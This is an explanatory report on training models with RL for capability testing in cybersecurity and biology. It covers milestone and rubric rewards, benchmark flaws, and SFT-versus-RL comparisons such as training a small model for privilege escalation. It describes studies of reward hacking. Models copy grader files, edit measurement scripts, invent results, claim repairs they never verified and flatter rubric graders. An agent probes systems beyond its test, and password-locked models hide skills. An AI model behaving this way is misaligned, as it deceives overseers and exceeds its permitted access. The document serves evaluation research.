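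In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used partial credit, most of which a program could check, because they judged CyberGym's final yes-or-no result too sparse for GRPO. Their planner, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes a short plan that suggests where to look and what kind of input to try. A second model, which they left unchanged, carries out the plan. They trained the planner first with SFT on recorded runs, then with GRPO.

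The plan's reward depends on how far the second model gets. The lowest milestones, such as finding the relevant code and submitting an input, come from the log of its actions. The higher ones come from CyberGym's own checker. An input that the checker accepts but that causes no crash earns 4 points, one that causes the wrong crash earns 8, and one that reproduces the intended flaw earns 12. Leaving aside a small bonus for short plans and a penalty for failed runs, the reward is

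R = log(1 + points)

Du and colleagues spaced the points so that the last step would dominate, but taking the logarithm undoes much of that. A wrong crash gets a reward of log 9 = 2.20, which is 86% of the log 13 = 2.56 for a full success.

The effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. The table gives the GRPO factors for three possible groups of eight attempts.

| Attempts in the group | Outcome | Factor with pass-or-fail reward | Factor with milestone reward |
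| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 no crash, 4 wrong crash | No crash | 0 | −1.00 |
| | Wrong crash | 0 | +1.00 |
| 4 no crash, 3 wrong crash, 1 success | No crash | −0.38 | −0.95 |
| | Wrong crash | −0.38 | +0.69 |
| | Success | +2.65 | +1.72 |
| 7 wrong crash, 1 success | Wrong crash | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| | Success | +2.65 | +2.65 |

In the first group, the planner learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, while the milestone reward trains it to aim for any crash. That is a sensible first step if causing some crash makes the right one more likely. In the second group, the milestone reward still reinforces wrong crashes even though there is a success to learn from. By the third group, the milestone reward corrects the planner just as a pass-or-fail reward would. Partial credit can therefore get training past the stage where every attempt fails, as long as successes eventually appear. On tasks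 where they never do, training keeps reinforcing wrong crashes.

The smaller rewards in Random-Crypto had a worse flaw, because they were given for neat formatting, which brings a model no closer to the flag. Milestone rewards are safer when a model can't easily earn any of them without getting closer to the goal.

Du and colleagues trained on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested on 200 others. The figures below are the percentage of test tasks solved within eight attempts.

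| Model carrying out the plan | Eight independent attempts | Retries with notes on earlier failures, no planner | Retries with notes, untrained planner | Retries with notes, trained planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 71.0 |

The trained planner beat the untrained one by 12 to 15 points with all three models, although Du and colleagues had trained it only on runs by GPT-5.4 mini. But the untrained planner was a weak baseline, since each model did better with notes on its own failures and no planner. The trained planner's advantage over notes alone was 4 to 7.5 points, and the confidence intervals overlap for all three models.

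The improvement on the first attempt is more impressive. GPT-5.4 mini solved 35% of tasks on its first try with a plan from the trained planner, compared with 24% with a plan from an untrained model, about the same as with no plan.

These results don't isolate the effect of partial credit, because Du and colleagues didn't report a planner trained with only SFT or one trained with RL on a pass-or-fail reward. The failures give some indirect evidence. Over the 600 test results, wrong crashes fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one, so training didn't teach the planner to settle for them. But tasks that ended one milestone earlier, with the target code running without crashing, rose from 1 to 74. Those may be near misses, or the planner may have learned to collect the points for reaching that milestone.

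With this approach, a worst-case tester also has to decide which system to measure. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 are closed models, so an adversary who trained a planner for them would still face OpenAI's safeguards. The planner and GLM 5.1 together solved 71%, which is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to avoid a closed model. One training pass through the 260 tasks takes 4,160 runs, or nearly 500 hours of machine time at about seven minutes per run.

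### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

A program can give the wrong reward if the task is flawed. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and judged 338 of them, or 22.4%, to have inconsistent materials. In 205 of these, the fixed version still contained a flaw that matched the task description, so a correct input could crash both versions and be marked as a failure. In another 110, the description and the recorded fix both concerned a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report.

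Language models did most of the labelling, and experts settled the disagreements. Reviewers rechecked 90 of the tasks without seeing the original labels and changed the labels on two. Du and colleagues offer some independent support in *Mastermind*, where they found three tasks on which CyberGym's own reference solution failed the check.

Ding and Wu then examined a full run in which GLM-5.3 attempted each task once, with up to four hours per task, and passed 85.3%. They compared each passing input's crash with the reference crash and, where the two didn't match, asked a language model to trace the cause. This procedure found that 89 of the 1,286 passes had triggered some other flaw, and another 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Counting only confirmed hits lowers the pass rate to 78.8%. In one task about a font library, GLM-5.3 hit a separate flaw that the maintainers had also repaired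 between the two versions. The check also rejected 20 inputs that appeared to hit the intended flaw, because they crashed both versions. Nobody has independently validated the verdicts on which flaw each input hit, so 78.8% is an estimate.

The 89 are errors if the test is meant to measure whether a model can follow a description to a particular bug. But a model that finds a different real flaw has still shown a dangerous skill, which matters when the purpose is to assess danger. Shi and colleagues take that view in their benchmark, which withholds the description and asks the model to find and repair any flaw in a program. GPT-5.4 found and repaired one in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair also stopped the crash from the intended flaw in only 22.2%. They count a repair as a success whether or not it stops that crash.

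The errors do more harm in training. If a correct input crashes both versions, the model gets the same reward as it would for a failure, and GRPO makes that solution less probable whenever another attempt in the group scores higher. A misleading description teaches the model to distrust descriptions, or at best adds noise.

Faulty tasks also limit what CyberGym can now measure. GLM-5.3 failed 221 tasks, and 104 of those are among the 338 that Ding and Wu labelled inconsistent. That leaves at most about 117 sound tasks, under 8% of the benchmark, on which further training of GLM-5.3 could show an improvement. A small gain could mean either that RL added little or that the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

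A model can also pass by remembering leaked answers. Generated puzzles avoid this by using fresh flags, but crash benchmarks use historical flaws whose fixes are public. Shi and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older flaws and 18.8% on the newer ones, which suggests that memory played little part. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones. Shi and colleagues treat this difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.19), but it could easily be real and the sample too small to show it.

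Al-Kaswan and colleagues let their agents search the web and filtered out pages that mentioned the flags or known write-ups. They acknowledge that the models may have seen such pages during training.

RL can also introduce leakage. Du and colleagues used different tasks for training and testing, but did not separate them by software project. The 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects, so the planner may have trained on programs that also appeared in the test.

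### Reward hacking

Even when a task is sound and its answer is secret, a model may be able to exploit the program that checks its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models do this. The tasks are ordinary office and engineering work, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, and none concerns security. Each can be done honestly but also offers shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file the grader left within reach, editing the script that measures speed, or inventing the results of a skipped step. Automatic rules flag this behaviour in the run logs, and a manual review agreed with the rules on 94% of a sample of flagged runs.

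The most direct comparison for RL is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 then had mainly supervised training, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had RL straight from the base model. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four groups of tasks. Thaman also found higher rates in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that relied more on RL.

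The DeepSeek comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because R1-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model usually learns to follow instructions. Skipping SFT may account for some of the difference. Thaman calls the comparison observational. A clean test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with SFT and others with RL, and count the shortcuts each copy takes.

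When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts as they were, V3's cheating rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Models also took shortcuts much more often in jobs of five or more linked steps, where the fifth step is the first that the model can't check for itself. Long cyber tasks are also hard and have many linked steps, so models are probably at least as likely to cheat on them.

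A held-out test will expose a model that has memorised the training tasks, but not one that has learned to trick the checking program, because the same trick will work on new tasks. For the final measurement, testers need a second kind of check, or someone has to read a sample of the attempts that passed. Ding and Wu's search for the cause of each crash is one such check. It changed the score by 6.6 points, even though it was looking for crashes caused by the wrong flaw rather than for cheating.

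Better-protected checks greatly reduce shortcuts. Thaman hid the grader's files, enforced strict output formats and verified each step separately, and shortcuts fell from 6.5% of cases to 0.8% while the success rate hardly changed. Shi and colleagues prevent the model from editing tests and build files, but in 200 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 they still found cases where it claimed a successful repair that it hadn't verified. A reward based on the model's own report would have reinforced those claims.

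An agent can also reach beyond the test environment. After the target machine shut down in one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the agent scanned the local network and had begun probing other systems when the researchers stopped it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation reached real systems outside the test. RL makes gaps in the test environment more likely to matter, because a training run repeats the task thousands of times and reinforces whatever scores well.

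## Biology and rewards given by a rubric or a model

A program can check results in cybersecurity because everything it has to inspect is on a computer, whereas results in biology usually appear in a laboratory. If a model advises a student on why an experiment failed, checking the advice means following it and seeing whether the experiment then works. This costs money and takes days, which is far too slow for scoring every rollout in an RL run.

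A program can check the answers to a few biology questions, such as which protein a stretch of DNA encodes. But testers mostly care about questions that ask for a diagnosis or a plan, which the model answers in prose. These questions may have several right answers, and an answer may be only partly right. Trainers who want to use RL in biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, therefore need another way to score answers.

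### Substitutes for a checking program

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine experiment, shows how the substitutes differ. It copies a chosen stretch of DNA many millions of times. It needs a DNA sample, an enzyme that does the copying, and primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. A machine heats and cools the mixture to drive each round of copying.

Suppose a student runs a PCR and gets no copies. A control she ran alongside it, with the same enzyme, primers and machine settings but DNA that had worked before, produced plenty. Only the DNA differed, so the fault is probably in her sample, which may contain too little DNA or a contaminant that blocks the enzyme.

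Trainers could offer four possible causes, one of them correct, and have a program check the model's choice against a key. But a model that guesses will pass about four of every sixteen rollouts, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before those correct guesses. The options also narrow the possible causes, while the student's real question comes without any options. Guessing correctly is much harder if the model must select every correct statement, as in VCT, because five statements allow 31 different selections.

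RL on multiple-choice questions can still work. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) cites an earlier project, Med-RLVR, in which a small model trained this way on clinical questions beat supervised baselines.

Trainers could instead drop the options, write a short reference answer and have a grading model judge whether the trained model's answer matches it. This suits questions whose answer is a name or a number. If the question is how many copies 30 perfect rounds of PCR make from one molecule, the grader should accept "2³⁰", "1.07 billion" and "about a billion". It also has to judge whether "more than a million", which is true, is precise enough. A bigger problem is that a reference answer includes only what its writer thought of. If the reference for the failed PCR is "contaminant", an answer that suggests too little DNA may score zero, although it is just as reasonable.

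A rubric works better for such questions because each criterion has a weight, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion and a program as the judge.

### A rubric for the failed reaction

Here is a four-item rubric for the student's question, with the verdicts on two answers. The focused answer explains that the control rules out problems with the enzyme, the primers and the machine. It attributes the failure to too little DNA or a contaminant and tells her to prepare a fresh sample. The other answer mentions the control, then lists every possible cause of a failed PCR, including a dead enzyme and badly designed primers, with a remedy or test for each.

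| Criterion | Weight | Focused answer | Answer listing every cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names too little DNA or a contaminant in the sample | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that the control worked | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a test to tell those two causes apart | 3 | No | Yes |
| Blames something that the control rules out | −4 | No | Yes |
| Score on the three positive items only | | 0.70 | 1.00 |
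| Score on all four items | | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The last row uses the formula from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which also gives credit for avoiding negative items:

reward = (weights of positive items met + weights of negative items avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

The focused answer gets (5 + 2 + 4)/14 and the long one (5 + 2 + 3)/14. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive weights alone, which would give 0.70 and 0.60 and keep the same order.

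The long answer contains the right diagnosis and a useful test, but the student would have to work out which of a dozen suggestions apply to her, and she asked because she couldn't do that. Without the negative item, training would push the model towards such answers. If one of eight attempts listed everything and the other seven were focused, GRPO would then give the list a factor of +2.65 and each focused answer −0.38. With the negative item, the list gets −2.65 and each focused answer gets +0.38.

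The negative item needs a large enough penalty to do this. The long answer earns 3 extra points for its test, so a penalty of 2 would leave it ahead. The grader must also notice the fault, because if it overlooks the fourth item, the long answer scores a perfect 1.00.

### How much rubric rewards improve a model

Most later work builds on a controlled comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to grade each answer. In one set of experiments, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

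| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 with no guidance | 23.9 |
| RL, grader gives a mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

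In all three rubric versions, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up marks for individual items.

Giving the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by physicians, if the model had a good answer to work from. So trainers may not need experts to write rubrics, but they still need someone who knows the answers. Differences of about a point mean little here, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

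The 15-point lead over SFT is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o-mini graded both the answers in RL training and the test. A model that had learned the grader's habits would do well on both. The SFT model had no chance to learn those habits, and the expert answers it trained on didn't show what the rubrics would reward.

A test with an answer key avoids using the same grader for training and testing. In separate experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubric-based training beat training on scores given without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of what the model learned from rubrics evidently carries over to questions graded without them.

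The result was 37.2% with or without the negative items in the rubrics. This seems to contradict the PCR example, but a model wrote those items, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect they were too vague to catch real mistakes.

Work in 2026 mostly concerned better rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects the relevant criteria for each medical question from a shared list. This worked better than either a fixed set of criteria or rubrics that a model wrote for each question, and it was competitive with training on HealthBench's own rubrics. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics edited by physicians trained a better model than the unedited drafts. But scores on tests of medical reasoning hardly changed, and the paper concludes that this kind of training mainly improves helpfulness and safety. It may therefore be less useful for worst-case testing, which is more concerned with whether a model can solve harder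 problems. Combining rubrics with checkable answers may help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which the two together worked better than either alone.

### Agreement between graders and experts

Before relying on a grading model, trainers can compare its verdicts with those of experts. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 100 medical and 100 science questions, using about 3,200 expert verdicts on individual criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight, however rare either is, and equals 100 when the grader always matches the experts. They tested GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-120b and three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as graders.

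| Grader | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Three leading models | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

On HealthBench, the better graders agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, and GPT-4o-mini is only four to six points behind. This small gap doesn't show that the cheaper grader is good enough for RL, because the experts judged answers by older models that nobody had trained against these graders. RL searches for answers that the grader scores highly, so the answers it produces exploit the grader's mistakes far more often than ordinary answers do.

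Rubrics make weak graders more useful. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the grading, the model that Gunjal and colleagues trained scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

### How training exploits the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b). In the medical runs, the model answered each of about 12,500 questions sixteen times in each of five passes, so the grader marked about a million answers. A panel of the three leading models judged the results but took no part in training.

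At each checkpoint, the whole panel rejected some of the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent new progress was false. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. These figures probably understate the problem, because a rejection had to be unanimous. Starting from a larger model didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points.

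HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, showed the same pattern. The model being trained started at 21.4%. When trained with the weak grader, it reached 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. With the strong grader, it finished at 31.6%.

The graders made similar mistakes whatever the subject. They sometimes gave full marks to an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On the PCR question, for example, an answer that only names a contaminant would get full marks for "names a contaminant and explains how to test for it". Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the one required. Each of these three types made up about a third of the mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, in nearly the same proportions.

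A model that answers in prose can cheat only by exploiting its reader's judgement, which is harder to spot than cheating by an agent that works with files and scripts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this cheating visible by deliberately adding weaknesses to a grader. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with a normal grader, and then with versions that gave a bonus to answers that contained particular words, praised themselves or offered blessings. Without a bonus, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1%. With the other two bonuses, it ended at 44.4% and 43.2%, so most of the gain from training was lost.

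The model took up blessings by about step 68 and the favoured words by step 91, but it didn't exploit self-praise until about step 460. It never exploited a fourth bonus, for a fixed layout, on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues found that habits already present in good answers spread sooner, since ordinary training reinforces them along with the useful content. Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers than in good ones. A short test run can therefore miss a weakness in the grader that the model would exploit with more training.

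### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect grader would reward the wrong thing if the rubric left something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the answers of the untrained model with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

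On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Their average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Real training had produced answers like the PCR answer that lists every cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead.

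Part of the reversal may come from bias in the judges, since language models can favor answers of a certain length and the largest loss was for conciseness. On HealthBench's questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, the overall loss was only 0.24 points. But factual correctness still fell by 0.42, which a bias against long answers doesn't easily explain.

They also put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, and the model then met about 75% of the medical criteria by weight. The model trained with the weak grader never got above 38% without seeing the rubric. One explanation is that the model already knew much of the material and RL only taught it, rather inefficiently, what graders look for. But nearly half of the weight was for stating specific facts, which a model can copy from the criterion. To measure how much a model has learned, a tester should compare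 it with the untrained model given good instructions that don't contain the answers.

### Which remedies work

The best-tested remedy is a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it raised the final HealthBench score by about 4 points and roughly halved the loss of overall quality, but it is considerably more expensive to run.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. All attempts in a GRPO group were graded on the same remaining criteria so that their scores could be compared. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results every 20 steps.

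On science questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200. By step 600 it had fallen to about 46% without dropout and about 53% with it. Dropping half of the criteria raised the average score over the last 200 steps by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. The peak scores hardly changed, so dropout slows the decline without making the best version of the model much better.

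Stopping at the right time would have helped more. At its peak, the ordinary science run was 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. This slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the peak is picked using the test scores, but the difference is large. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training grader's marks keep rising after the test scores peak. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much per word, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every rollout.

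Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

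Trainers can also look for exploitation in the training records. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers without access to the uncorrupted scores. It detected the planted weakness in all six runs where the model had exploited one, and the better version of the agent estimated when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted weakness, whereas real graders have many. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

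As with checking programs, the final test needs a different grader from the one used in training. If that grader scores only the last checkpoint, the test may underestimate what an adversary could achieve, since an adversary would keep the best checkpoint. Testers therefore need to score checkpoints with an independent grader throughout the run, choose the best one, and measure it on a separate set of questions.

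### What a text score can certify about laboratory work

A perfect score shows only that the model wrote what experts consider a good answer. It takes an experiment to find out whether that answer helps someone in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest controlled test of this.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stand in for skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

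The main endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). Hong and colleagues had expected rates of about 40% and 19%. At the much lower success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results are weak evidence of some benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis of all the tasks together, which estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical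 task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so language models may have had no effect or made success less likely.

The participants used mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. The trial can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026, or a model retrained for biology, would do. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

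The study by Hong and colleagues is more informative about the tests. They chose the models partly for their results on ProtocolQA and VCT, the kind of test on which leading models were already beating experts. Yet the models made little measurable difference to whether a novice finished the work. One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

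This makes a high text score weaker evidence that a model would give novices practical help. It applies less to people with some training, who can ask better questions and discard bad advice. They may gain more from the same model, and the worst-case adversary may well have such training.

As in cybersecurity, low scores are more informative than high ones, but in biology this depends on the grader. A strict rubric can fail an unusual but workable answer, and a lenient one can pass a long list of guesses.

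Gunjal's and Mahmoud's groups compared their graders with people's judgements of text, not with the results of experiments. Researchers could compare a rubric with experimental results using a harmless procedure such as PCR. They could give answers that scored high on the rubric to some students whose reactions had failed and low-scoring answers to others, then count how many in each group got the reaction to work. If the high-scoring answers didn't help more, the rubric would be measuring something other than useful advice.

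## Experiments that compare supervised and reinforcement training

RL uses more computing time than SFT, so a tester with a fixed budget needs to know which method produces the more capable model for the same money. Few experiments test this directly. Most give the two methods unequal resources, and those that equalise computing time usually leave out the cost of the demonstrations.

### What "similar cost" has to count

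Computing time is the easiest cost to measure. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, estimated it by counting arithmetic operations. Training a model with N weights on one token takes about 6N operations, and running the model on one token takes about 2N. SFT only trains, so each token of a demonstration costs 6N. RL also has to produce the attempts. In one of their tasks, the model processed about six tokens while making attempts for every token it trained on, so each token of training cost

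6N + 6 × 2N = 18N

RL uses three times as much computation as SFT when both methods train on the same amount of text. The difference in processor time may be larger in tasks with tools, because the processors can sit idle while a command runs.

Demonstrations can cost almost nothing or more than the rest of the experiment combined. Worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles are free because a program can generate them. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and takes two hours to write each demonstration, 500 demonstrations cost $100,000. A stronger model that can already do the task can write them for a few dollars.

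Experts also spend time writing rubrics, checking tasks and finding training settings that work. Researchers often have several failed runs before a successful one, and the published cost may cover only the successful run.

RL also needs task environments, such as simulated computers, where the model can act and a program can check the results. SFT doesn't need them if people write the demonstrations. But if a stronger model produces the demonstrations by attempting the tasks, SFT needs the same environments, so a tester who uses both methods pays for them only once.

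A fair experiment would train three models on the same total budget, one with SFT alone, one with RL alone and one with SFT followed by RL, then test them on the same held-out tasks. None of the experiments below does all of this.

### A small model on a security task

OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning on capture-the-flag challenges as part of its gpt-oss test, but the most detailed measurement of what supervised and reinforcement training each add in security is in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026). Normann, Happe and colleagues at TU Wien trained Qwen3-4B on privilege escalation, which means getting from an ordinary account on a computer to full administrator control.

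Ten generators produced practice machines, each with one known type of weakness and with random names and passwords. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, broke into these machines, and SFT trained the small model on 2,000 of DeepSeek's successful runs. In RL, the small model then practised on the generated machines itself, with a reward that depended mainly on a protected-file check.

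The final test used 12 machines from an existing benchmark. Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's passwords, file names and other specific details out of the training data, and did not look at the benchmark while choosing settings. Each version of the model attempted each machine ten times, with up to 20 rounds per attempt. A round is one reply from the model together with the commands it issues.

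| Version of the model | Successes in 120 runs | Success rate | Failures left | Computing cost of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 49 | 40.8% | 71 | |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2% | 25 | about $15 |
| After SFT and RL | 112 | 93.3% | 8 | about $106 |

SFT raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, to 79%, and RL then raised it by another 14. RL could have added at most 21 points, so it is fairer to compare the share of remaining failures each stage removed. SFT removed 46 of 71 (65%), and RL removed 17 of 25 (68%).

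Normann and colleagues report a total training cost of $121.08. The table divides this between SFT and RL using the hours they recorded for each stage and their price of $2.29 per hour for each graphics processor. RL cost about seven times as much as SFT to remove a similar share of failures. They didn't test what another $106 of SFT would have achieved, so it is unclear whether RL was good value. They also didn't test RL alone, although it was probably feasible, because the released model already succeeded in 41% of test runs, which was probably often enough for RL to learn from.

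More careful SFT might have closed some of the gap. Normann and colleagues compared six ways of preparing the demonstrations, and the resulting models solved between 51.4% and 73.2% of held-out practice machines. The best demonstrations came from a teacher without access to the solution and included its full reasoning. They suspect that such runs show how to explore and recover from dead ends, which a teacher with the answer doesn't need to do. The 22-point difference between the best and worst models is larger than the 14 points that RL later added on the same kind of machine.

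The $121 also leaves out most of the work. It excludes collecting the demonstrations, which probably cost only about $10 if the practice machines were about as expensive to solve as the test machines, and the time spent writing the ten generators, which may have been the largest cost. It also excludes most of the trial runs, because Normann and colleagues ran RL for 1,000 steps with each of four rewards but counted only the first 300 steps of the run they chose. If every step took about the same time, the four runs cost about $1,400.

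SFT was cheap here because a strong teacher was available. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 99.2% of the test runs, and anyone can download it, so someone who wanted the skill and had enough hardware could use the teacher directly. The study therefore measures how well a small model can catch up with a larger one. A worst-case tester usually starts with one of the best open models, so there is no stronger open model to copy, and closed models have safeguards that could prevent copying. SFT would then need human experts, and its price advantage could disappear.

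RL's gain also varied between tests. Normann and colleagues later repeated the benchmark with 240 new runs for each of three versions of the instructions. RL scored 9, 15 and 13 points higher than SFT. SFT scored 39, 51 and 54 points higher than the released model, mainly because the released model did much worse with shorter instructions.

Eleven of the 17 extra successes after RL came from two machines on which the SFT model often ran out of rounds. In the repeat test, giving the SFT model 60 rounds raised its score only from 80.8% to 82.5%, so extra rounds alone would not have been enough. RL seems to have taught the model to finish attacks that it had previously abandoned or carried out too slowly.

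#### The withheld task family

The RL model succeeded in every run on 11 of the 12 machines. The remaining machine had a type of weakness that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. On that machine, the RL model succeeded in two of ten runs and the SFT model in none, a difference that could easily be chance. With 60 rounds, the RL model succeeded in three.

The RL model usually recognised the weakness but could not complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model with no training on these tasks, succeeded in all ten runs, so the small model probably lacked knowledge that the larger one already had. If so, this fits the theoretical prediction that RL teaches facts poorly. However, the result comes from only one machine, and the training data had no demonstrations for this weakness, so it doesn't favour SFT either.

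#### Longer training and the bonus for speed

Normann and colleagues tested the model on held-out practice machines every 100 steps. The SFT model they started from solved 76% of these machines. The table gives the best and final scores for each reward.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Success, with a bonus for using few rounds | 90% | 75% |
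| Success, with a bonus for taking little time | 90% | 87% |
| Success, with both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high while the held-out scores fell, which suggests that the models were overfitting. Each score rests on 100 runs, so a fall of three or five points could be chance, and picking the best of ten checkpoints inflates the peak scores. Still, a tester who assumed that more RL always reveals more ability would have spent about three times as much and probably ended up with a worse model.

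The bonus for using few rounds lowered the final score by eight points, both alone and combined with the time bonus. Normann and colleagues think it taught the models a shortcut. The models often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before looking for evidence of a weakness, which works badly on machines that differ from the training set. The researchers chose the time bonus alone for the final model. The ranking of the four rewards is uncertain because each was tested in only one training run.

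### Recovering a skill that a model already has

Normally nobody knows how good a model could become, so a tester can't tell how far short a training method has fallen. Researchers can get around this by hiding a skill in a model. In an early example, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, aiming to match the model's score with it.

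With good demonstrations, SFT needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little text. With poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the retrained model scored higher than Llama 7B but stayed below the target however many examples it saw.

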